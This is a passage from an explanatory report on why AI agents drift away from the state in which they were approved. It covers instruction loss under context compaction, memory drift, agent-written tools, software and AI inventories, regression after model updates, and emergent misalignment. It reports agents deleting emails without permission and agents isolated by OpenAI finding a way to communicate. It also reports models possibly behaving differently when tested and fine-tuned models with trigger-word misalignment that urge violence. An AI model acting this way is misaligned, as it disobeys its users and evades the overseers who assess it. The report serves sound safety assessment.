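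Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the situation in an experiment (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). They gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox to review and told it not to act until instructed. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted emails without permission in none of the 100 sessions before this compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

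Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number only to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may partly explain why the number didn't fall further. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the scripted message, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials.

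Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions, and checked which ones survived compaction. On average, 17% survived. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another.

Chen tested seven models on nine tasks in which an instruction prohibited an action, such as emailing outsiders or spending more than $100. None of the models broke the instruction while they had it in full. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time. Over 27 attempts per model, the rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's Social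 Security number.

GLM-5.1 did well because of the summaries it wrote. It broke company-specific rules in 7% of attempts when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek. An assessor therefore needs to know which model writes the summaries as well as which one acts on them. Tight word limits, which Chen used in the main tests, also make losses more likely. Summaries of up to 300 words kept 88% of instructions, but those limited to 15 words kept only 23%.

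Losses can accumulate, because a second compaction usually summarises the first summary along with the newer text. In Chen's tests, violations rose to 78% after four rounds. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly compacted the instruction files of 20 real agents, using the prompt from Claude Code. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained. The test counted surviving rules but did not check whether agents broke the missing ones.

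*CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that summarises only the newest part of a session, so that errors in one summary do not carry over into the next. But older summaries drop out of the context. An instruction given once at the start could therefore disappear at the second compaction, unless the agent had repeated it in the meantime.

The company might not notice any of this. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that information can be lost between steps while every component reports success. They propose ways to measure the connection between successive messages, but have not yet tested whether these would detect a lost instruction.

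Developers can prevent much of the loss by keeping instructions out of the text that gets summarised. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the software preserved. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract users' instructions and add them back after each summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Such a program has to recognise the instructions, and some are easy to miss. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini identified every safety rule phrased as a command, but only 62% of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Checking whether removing a sentence could make some action unsafe raised this to 90%.

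In the example, the assessor would have to find out where the software keeps the rule about outside emails and then test the agent after several compactions. The day 1 assessment is still right about new sessions, because each starts with the instruction restored and no faulty summary.

### Memory carried between tasks

By day 45, the agent has saved several weeks of notes about staff, suppliers and past requests. When it starts a task, it searches the notes and adds anything relevant to its context. The notes persist between sessions, so the agent now differs from the one the assessor approved.

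Harmless notes that an assistant saves while in use can lead it to give a harmful answer later. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handled two authorised emails about severance pay, one granting an employee £15,000 and the other granting a colleague £25,000. It saved a summary giving £15,000 to £25,000 as the range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure nobody had authorised.

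Counting an agent's mistakes over time is a poor way to measure this effect, because the agent's work changes too. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through an Enron employee's mailbox from the months before the company collapsed, violations increased both with and without memory as the emails grew more sensitive. To vary only the memory, they saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and asked the agent the same 40 questions with each copy, without letting it save anything new. They attributed an unsafe response to memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to the saved notes.

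Researchers tested eight kinds of memory in simulated medical and university offices, with about 4,000 interactions each, and on Enron mailboxes. In systems that search widely through old notes, the rate of unsafe responses generally rose as the memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% in the simulated offices. In systems with short-term memory, which favours recent material, the rate stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. These rates do not show how often deployed assistants make such mistakes, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused at least one system to fail. Randomly chosen questions produced lower rates but the same upward trend.

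Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that operate a computer directly. They gave OpenClaw and a similar system, SecLaw, 20 programming tasks, each involving a saved note that could lead the agent to expose passwords or other credentials. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposure became more common as the notes accumulated. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. These rates represent two and six failures out of 20 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

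Memory can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling it to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

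The change may come suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe answers jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was a single simulated run, so the timing can't be generalised, but it shows that one incident can alter an agent after a long stable period.

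In the example, the assessor would have to read the saved notes, check how the agent selects them, and repeat the day 1 tests with a copy of the current memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that agents save as little as possible, in a form that people can review and delete. It also acknowledges that existing research does not establish how common memory failures are in deployed systems.

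### Tools, workflows and training data

On day 70, the agent writes and saves a small program that removes personal details from customer lists. Two weeks later, it runs the program on employees' medical records. The program removes names and phone numbers but leaves ages and postcodes, which could be enough to identify someone. Shao and colleagues saw an agent make this kind of mistake in one of their test cases.

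Shao and colleagues also ran 25 pairs of tasks on agents built on eight models. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second called for the same tool in a riskier setting. For example, an agent that had written a program to unpack archives might then receive one designed to place files where they don't belong. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these, the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. They built each test around a known type of security flaw, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all self-made tools are dangerous. But the failures with sound tools suggest that reviewing a tool's code once is not enough.

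Some systems also revise their own workflows. Shao and colleagues let an optimiser revise a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its performance. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model stayed the same. The new workflow generated three answers and tended to select the more detailed one, which could be more harmful when the request was harmful.

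Other systems retrain their own models on tasks they generate. Shao and colleagues followed two 7-billion-parameter models through 200 steps of this training, tested them every ten steps, and found a gradual decline in safety. For one self-trained model, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. An office agent that uses a model through an API normally cannot change the model's weights, so these results mainly concern organisations that run their own models.

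The assessor would have to list the tools the office agent has written since day 1, review their code, and test them on the kinds of data the agent now handles. If the agent could also revise its workflow or weights, the assessor would have to repeat the original safety tests on the current version.

### The day 90 review

If the assessor repeats the day 1 tests in new sessions with an empty memory, the agent may well pass them all again. But the agent that employees use has three months of notes and a program that handles medical records badly. The assessor needs to test a copy of that agent, including its memory and tools.

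Restarting the agent would have ended the effects of the long conversation on day 5 and the faulty summary on day 20. The assessor could have looked for both problems on day 1 by filling a session with routine work until the software had compacted it several times. Nobody could have tested the notes and the program on day 1, because they did not exist yet. Deleting them would return the agent to its approved state, but the company would lose any useful information the agent had saved.

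A restart doesn't always help even with the first kind of change. If an agent runs for weeks in one session, nothing clears its context, and if it saves a faulty summary to memory, the error carries over to later sessions. A restart also can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

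## Shifting boundaries and hidden workings

On day 90, the assessor could at least read the office agent's notes and the program it had written, because both were on the company's computers. But an agent can also depend on outside services. It might check prices on a website, ask a supplier's agent for a delivery date, and book a courier through another company's tool. The assessor may not know which of these services the agent will use, and usually can't see how they work. The model that chooses among them is just as hard to inspect.

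### Listing the parts

Organisations commonly track a system's parts with an inventory. For ordinary software, this is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, the components those contain, and so on. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a company with accurate SBOMs can quickly look up which of its programs contain it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from more than a dozen other countries have agreed on what such a list should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence and identifiers, the components it depends on, and a content hash that would reveal a changed file. Whoever compiles the list also records when they made it and with which tool, and marks any missing information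 as unknown or withheld. Each new version or update of the software should get a new SBOM.

CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that a company can ignore a newly reported flaw if the affected component isn't listed. An incomplete SBOM can therefore give false reassurance. Completeness is harder for cloud software, which CISA acknowledges changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. CISA mentions automated snapshots as a partial answer.

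Inventories of AI systems need additional entries. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of these entries in seven groups: the inventory itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. One entry describes how data moves between the parts, including outside services and the protocols that agents use to communicate. That entry covers some of the "glue" that Nurse and colleagues found missing from every assessment practice in 2017.

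For a model that another company runs, though, the most useful entry, a hash of the model's weights, will often be unknown. The G7 group recommends recording the hash, and tells authors who have no access to the weights file to mark the hash as unknown. A customer who uses the model through an API has no access to the file and has only the name and version the provider supplies, which can stay the same when the model changes.

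The G7 group also considered an entry for the system's autonomy, which could help an assessor judge how much damage a compromised system might do. It decided against a separate entry, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. As a result, an agent that asks before acting and one that doesn't could have very similar inventories.

*AgentRiskBOM*, mentioned earlier, is one attempt to fill such gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes another, an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add the system prompt, the initial contents of the agent's memory and the tool servers it connects to. The Agent Bill of Materials is still only a concept, with no agreed standard or working tool. It would have described the office agent well on day 1, but by day 45 the initial memory would have been a small part of what the agent had saved.

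### How complete the lists are

Software inventories have existed for much longer than AI inventories, but the tools that produce them still disagree about what to include. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular tools on 2,050 projects in the programming language JavaScript and 1,276 in Rust. They compared the results with each project's lockfile, a file that records the exact version of every component the project installs. On average, the tools found these shares of the components:

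| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test software but which don't run in the finished product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components used in production and none of the 4,930 used in development. Leaving them out is defensible for assessing what an attacker could exploit in the running program. But attackers have also targeted development tools, and assessing that risk requires the longer list. Prado and colleagues point out that the SBOM standards specify how to describe a component but do not define precisely which components to include. Two careful assessors could therefore produce very different inventories of the same program.

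Some omissions are harder to defend. Syft leaves out development dependencies for one JavaScript package manager but includes them for two others. The version of cdxgen in the study skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples". When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists, and a hurried reader could conclude that the programs had no outside components.

The entries can also have gaps. None of the three tools filled in the supplier of any component, so an assessor would have to find out separately whom to ask about a change. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it evaluated was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which studied the inventories that the code-hosting site GitHub generates automatically, security tools must either report flaws that may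 not apply or ignore a component when its version number is missing or inexact.

AI inventories are even less complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated an inventory for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The generator read each model's public information and scored the inventory out of 100, mainly by how many of the expected fields it could fill.

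The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every inventory had the model's name and version, but only 39.35% listed any datasets, 16.74% mentioned technical limitations, and 9.76% included an assessment of safety risks. Almost all had the description field filled in, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text there.

These figures depend on the generator as well as on the models' publishers. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 inventories, probably because the generator failed to extract it, not because every publisher left it out. Differences between models are better evidence of uneven documentation. Of the models whose inventories listed both a research paper and datasets, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that listed neither.

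### Tools chosen during the task

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) notes that bills of materials, which list a program's components, rely almost entirely on what developers declare in advance and omit dependencies that appear only when the software runs. Programmers of ordinary software decide in advance which functions a program can call and when, but in an agent, the model makes many of those decisions during the task.

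Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Someone who wants to offer a tool, such as a database search, runs an MCP server that any application following the standard can use. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use such servers.

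The study found no standard place for an MCP application to declare its servers. Most programming languages have one for ordinary components, so inventory tools can find them. Of the MCP applications, 85.2% kept their server list in a file, but developers had not settled on a common file name. One application, ChatMCP, uses a file on phones and desktop computers but stores the list in the browser when it runs on the web.

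An assessor who finds the list learns only which servers the agent could use. The model decides which of their tools to run, and only 37.2% of the applications had a step that blocked a tool until a person agreed. Logs are a better guide to what an agent has done, and 90.8% of the applications recorded at least part of their tool use. An assessor could compare the log with the inventory to look for tools that nobody had assessed. But the log can't show which tool the model will choose next, and it normally won't include any further services that a remote tool contacts.

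The material an agent reads also affects what it does. A supplier might change the prices on its web page after the assessment, and the agent would act on the new ones. A tool can return text that contains instructions, which the model may follow. Even if the assessment lists the website or the tool server, its contents can still change.

Agents can also make connections that nobody planned. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR.

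A register is broader, with one entry for each agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the origins, design, capabilities and safety features of 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Its entries may become outdated quickly. According to the index's *Further Details*, 24 of the 30 agents were released or received major updates to their agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The compilers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only 23% replied. A company can also keep a register of the agents its own staff use, but someone would have to update an agent's entry whenever an employee connected a new tool.

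### AI used inside its developer

The boundary may be hardest to draw inside the companies that build the most capable models. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine internal deployment, where a developer uses an AI system for its own work without making it available to outsiders. They base their argument on the features of such systems and legal texts, and do not measure how often the problems they describe occur.

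An AI system sold to customers has fairly clear boundaries. Customers use it through a defined interface with limited permissions, and they expect their own software to keep working, so the developer has a reason to release distinct, stable versions. Inside the company, employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, connect the system to other AI systems, and let it edit code or start training runs. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A safety test of the public version may therefore reveal little about an internal version built from the same model.

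Suppose a developer assesses an internal coding assistant in January. In February, one team trains a copy on the company's private code, another lets a copy run experiments, and a third links a copy to several other agents. By March the company has three systems that the January assessment does not accurately describe.

None of these changes involves a release, which would normally prompt a review. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system can move gradually from an experiment to something staff rely on, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A company could require a review before employees get access, but teams would still make copies and add permissions afterwards. Where the law requires a new assessment after a material change, the developer largely decides what is material.

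Internal systems can also change one another. A coding assistant might alter software that another AI system depends on, or start a training run that affects the company's next model. Kwon and Casper therefore describe such a system as a node in an evolving network and argue that no single checkpoint, such as a review of its outputs, would capture the combined risk.

Outsiders have even less information about internal systems. Users, researchers and journalists can report problems with a public product, but regulators may not know that an internal system exists, so they don't know to ask for records about it. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to register with the state, but Kwon and Casper note that registration identifies the companies, not the systems they use internally.

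### Why nobody can explain the system

After deciding what belongs to the system, an assessor still has to understand how it works. A system can be opaque for technical or commercial reasons, or because an organisation has lost knowledge it once had, and these causes call for different remedies.

Technical opacity means that nobody can work out a system's behaviour from its parts, even with full access to the system, including its weights. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) contrasts AI models with power grids. An engineer can draw a diagram of a grid's generators, lines and transformers and calculate how reliable the whole grid is. A modern AI model does not break down into parts in this way, despite research into its internal mechanisms.

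Commercial secrecy means somebody has the information but won't share it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of only four of the 30 agents had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. Published tests of the underlying model are less useful because they do not cover the agent's tools, memory and permissions. A contract or a law can overcome secrecy, for example by giving an auditor access to information that customers can't see.

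Practitioners told Nurse and colleagues in 2018 that organisational knowledge disappears when people leave. It also disappears when records expire. A year after the first audit, Facchini could no longer confirm which model version had answered, and no contract can recover a record that nobody kept. The problem may grow as AI systems write more software. Kwon and Casper note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code. Some of that code may never have had an employee who knew why it works as it does.

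A system can have more than one of these problems. For example, a provider may withhold its test results and also be unable to explain them. Under CISA's rule, authors must mark missing information as unknown or withheld, so an assessor can tell whether asking again might produce an answer.

### What clean tests can establish

Assessors who can't look inside a system have to rely on testing its behavior. Suppose an assessor gives the office agent 10,000 tasks, and it never emails an outsider without asking first. The agent might still do so occasionally, and the number of tests limits how confidently the assessor can rule that out.

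Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million tasks. The agent's true failure rate may be much lower, or zero. But an agent that fails just under 300 times in a million would have about a one in twenty chance of passing every test, so the assessor can't confidently rule out that rate.

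An agent that failed at that rate while handling 1,000 tasks a day would send about 27 unauthorised emails in the 90 days before the next review. That might be tolerable if the emails contained nothing sensitive, but not if they contained medical records. The assessor would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million.

The formula also assumes that each test provides new information. An assessor might produce 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the agent reacts the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the assessor has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. Facchini's audit had the same problem, since its thousands of calls used only 36 founder names.

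The bound applies only to the version the assessor tested. If the provider changes the model the next day, the 10,000 results may still be useful, but the assessor would need new tests to find out whether the new version behaves similarly. An inexpensive check like the one Chauvin and colleagues designed could show that the model had changed, but not whether it still asked before emailing outsiders.

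Test conditions matter just as much. Suppose 1% of the agent's real tasks come late in long sessions, the tests included none of these, and the agent fails every one of them. Its overall failure rate would be 10,000 in a million, more than 30 times the bound. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent had no failures in 100 sessions before compaction, which would give a bound of about 3% if the sessions were independent. After compaction, it failed in 30 of those same sessions.

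The bound also offers little protection against an attacker, because it describes how often the agent fails on tasks like those in the tests. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes the agent fail and can then use it repeatedly.

### When tests differ from use

Testers often leave out conditions that turn out to matter, as Summer Yue did by trying the agent on a small inbox. A better test might have revealed the problem in advance, but only if someone had thought of the missing condition.

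A model might also react to signs that it is being tested. Test questions tend to be short and self-contained, while real work comes with old emails, typing errors and half-finished files. A model could detect these differences and change its behaviour, with or without anything like an intention to deceive. Wisakanto and colleagues, citing work by Laine and colleagues, say that one way a model can change its behaviour is by reasoning about its own situation. They also warn that some capabilities may appear only in deployment. They give these as reasons why AI is hard to assess, but do not estimate how large the effect is.

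If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, running more tests of the same kind won't help. A million tests without a failure would lower the upper bound on its failure rate in tests to three in a million, but its failure rate in use could still be anything.

Assessors can reduce the difference between tests and normal use by building tests from real tasks and running them in a copy of the agent's working environment, with the same memory, tools and permissions. They can also compare the results with logs of what the agent does in normal use. But real tasks may contain private information, and the copied environment must not send real emails or move real money, limits that a capable model might notice.

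### Calculating the risk of rare failures

Other industries also have to assess accidents too rare or too costly to observe in tests. Their engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core.

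A cooling system might have two pumps, either of which is enough to run it, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. But if both depend on a power supply with a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing the cooling rises to about 101 in a million, nearly all of it from the power supply. Engineers can use this calculation to decide what to fix first, but to make it they need to know the parts, how often each one fails, and which failures have a common cause.

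Wisakanto and colleagues explain that an AI model has no separate parts whose failure rates an assessor could combine, and that retraining or a new release can change how it makes decisions. They compare assessing its risks to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. An AI system may also fail in ways its engineers did not anticipate, and assessors have little or no past data on new or very rare kinds of harm.

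Common causes of error are a particular problem when one model checks another. A company might have a second model review the office agent's emails, then multiply the two error rates and be reassured by the small result. The calculation is valid only if the models make mistakes independently. Facchini found the same preference for founders from elite universities in models from five providers, so a second model might well approve the first one's mistake.

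Wisakanto and colleagues try to keep the method's discipline without requiring known failure rates. Their assessors start from the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and the actions its surroundings allow, rather than from a list of components. They consider what harm each of these features could lead to, then trace the steps from the feature to the eventual harm to society. For each scenario, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

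This approach suits an opaque agent better than a fault diagram does. An assessor can start from possible harms without a full inventory, much as Nurse and colleagues suggested in 2017. A run of 10,000 relevant clean tests can still help set the top of a band. The written assumptions also help at the next review. If the office agent scored low because it had no access to medical records, a reviewer who learns that it now has access can see which estimate to redo.

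The bands show uncertainty, but they can become very wide. Suppose the office agent leaks a medical record only if it loses an instruction, then emails an outsider, and then attaches the wrong file. The assessor puts the chance of the first step between one in 100 and one in 10, gives the second step the same range once the first has happened, and puts the third between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Multiplying the lowest figures gives a one in ten million chance of a leak, and multiplying the highest gives one in 10,000. A company might accept the lower risk but not the higher one.

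Broad bands avoid the false precision that worried practitioners in the 2018 study, but their accuracy still depends on the assessor's judgement. The method's cycle of analysis and testing also takes place within a single assessment, so someone still has to notice when a written assumption stops being true.

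## Tracing a change to its effects

Written assumptions help a reviewer only if someone can tell which ones a change affects. Even a provider that knows exactly what it changed in an AI model may not know how else the model's behavior has changed as a result.

### From ordinary code to learned models

Suppose a programmer changes the function that calculates sales tax in an online shop. A search of the code finds every part that uses the function, perhaps the checkout page and the monthly accounts. The programmer can then search for whatever uses those parts, and continue until the list stops growing. Anything not on the list, such as the page for resetting a password, should work as before. This method can miss some effects, because programs also affect each other through shared databases or an overloaded server, but it reduces how much the programmer has to check.

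A learned model doesn't come with a list of what a change will affect. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, attributes this problem to what it calls entanglement. A model combines its inputs to make each prediction, so the weight it gives to one input depends on the others. Say a bank's model scores loan applicants by income, occupation and postcode, and engineers remove the postcode. When they retrain the model, it relies more on income and occupation, which carry some of the same information, and scores can change for applicants everywhere. The paper sums this up as "changing anything changes everything", and applies the principle to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

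The phrase exaggerates a little, since most predictions may stay the same. But nobody can be sure in advance that a change will leave any particular part of the model's behaviour unaffected. In a language model, the same weights produce emails, code and refusals, so training that improves one of these adjusts weights the others use too. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that new errors were common after even the slightest changes to how a model was trained.

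### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Average scores can hide many of them.

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 cases from 80% to 85%, so that it gets 850 right instead of 800. The update may have fixed 50 cases and broken none. But the new version gets 150 wrong, and the old version might have got all of those right, in which case the update fixed 200 cases and broke 150. The accuracy figures are compatible with any number of newly broken cases from 0 to 150. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, the expected number would be 120 (15% of the 800 that used to be right). Successive versions probably struggle with many of the same cases, which would make the true number lower.

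Published rates of negative flips use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, divides by all cases, which would make the worst outcome here 15%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which would make it 18.75%.

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the shares of formerly correct answers that became wrong on four of their six tests:

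| Update | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

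Average accuracy rose in 19 of these 20 comparisons. The highest rate comes from a weak model. The older Mistral solved only 449 of the competition problems, and the newer one failed 248 of those, although it did slightly better overall. The knowledge questions were multiple choice and the models answered them without reasoning first, so some of the older models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses. An earlier study, *MUSCLE* (2024), also found rates above 60% in some updates, and more negative flips where the overall improvement was small.

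Each model in Sheng and Lu's study answered each question once, with its randomness switched off. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied larger commercial models. They put 900 questions on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each model answered each question 50 times. Comparing each pair of models on each of the three subjects gave nine comparisons. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

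The average rose in six of the nine, but in those six, results got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. In mathematics, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, doing reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. Xu and Wu chose tests that these models passed only some of the time, so a typical workload might show fewer changes.

They also checked what a company would see if it ran each question only once per model. Across the nine comparisons, single answers switched from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable declines. There were 175 such switches in total, so about half came from questions on which the model had not reliably become worse. A company that tests once before an update and once after it would miss most of the real declines and investigate many changes that might be due to chance.

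Whether a decline matters depends on how a customer uses the answers. On the instruction tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person reading the replies might not notice the difference, but software that requires an exact format could stop working.

Returning to the old version can do more damage than the update did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 nearly doubled the number of exactly correct judgements and caused new errors at a rate of 6.7%. Reversing such a successful update would undo everything it fixed. In the worst case from the example above, a company that reversed the update would regain 150 cases and lose 200.

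Sheng and Lu tried to predict which cases would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' token probabilities diverged. No signal worked best for every task and update. Confidence did well on the knowledge questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. In normal use nobody knows which those are, and on the full set the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, and accuracy clearly improved in one of the three trials they report. Most customers of commercial models couldn't use this method because it requires access to the model's internal workings and a copy of the old version.

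### Side effects of narrow training

A negative flip occurs on a task that someone is already measuring, but a change can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to its purpose. The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. Its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. Asked for philosophical thoughts, it might reply that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes suggested violence to people asking for ordinary advice. On eight selected questions, it gave answers classed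 as misaligned 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same kind of fine-tuning. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment and ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a security class. They therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content. A reviewer who checked only whether the training code ran correctly would have no reason to expect the misalignment.

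Some versions would also be hard to catch in tests. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular word appeared in the request. They also found that asking for answers in a code format made misaligned answers more common, including in models that had seemed unaffected when answering in plain text. An assessor who used only plain questions could have approved those models.

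Other researchers have reproduced the effect but found it less common than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the original team had registered in advance, compared with the 20% the team reported for the eight selected ones. They wrote 240 new prompts and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety somewhat. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models twice each, with different random starting points. The effect appeared both times in only two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and once in three others.

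Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one without a significant effect. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. Betley and colleagues, who followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, concluded that the task and the side effect developed too closely together for early stopping to be a simple solution. Even if Schreiber and Goldstein are right, a developer has to test for the side effect at each stage to know when to stop.

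The size of the effect may also depend on details that look trivial. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that differences in response length explained much of the result. Some apparent cures also hide the behaviour without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that three mitigations lowered the overall rate of misaligned answers, but that certain contexts, including harmless ones, could still trigger them.

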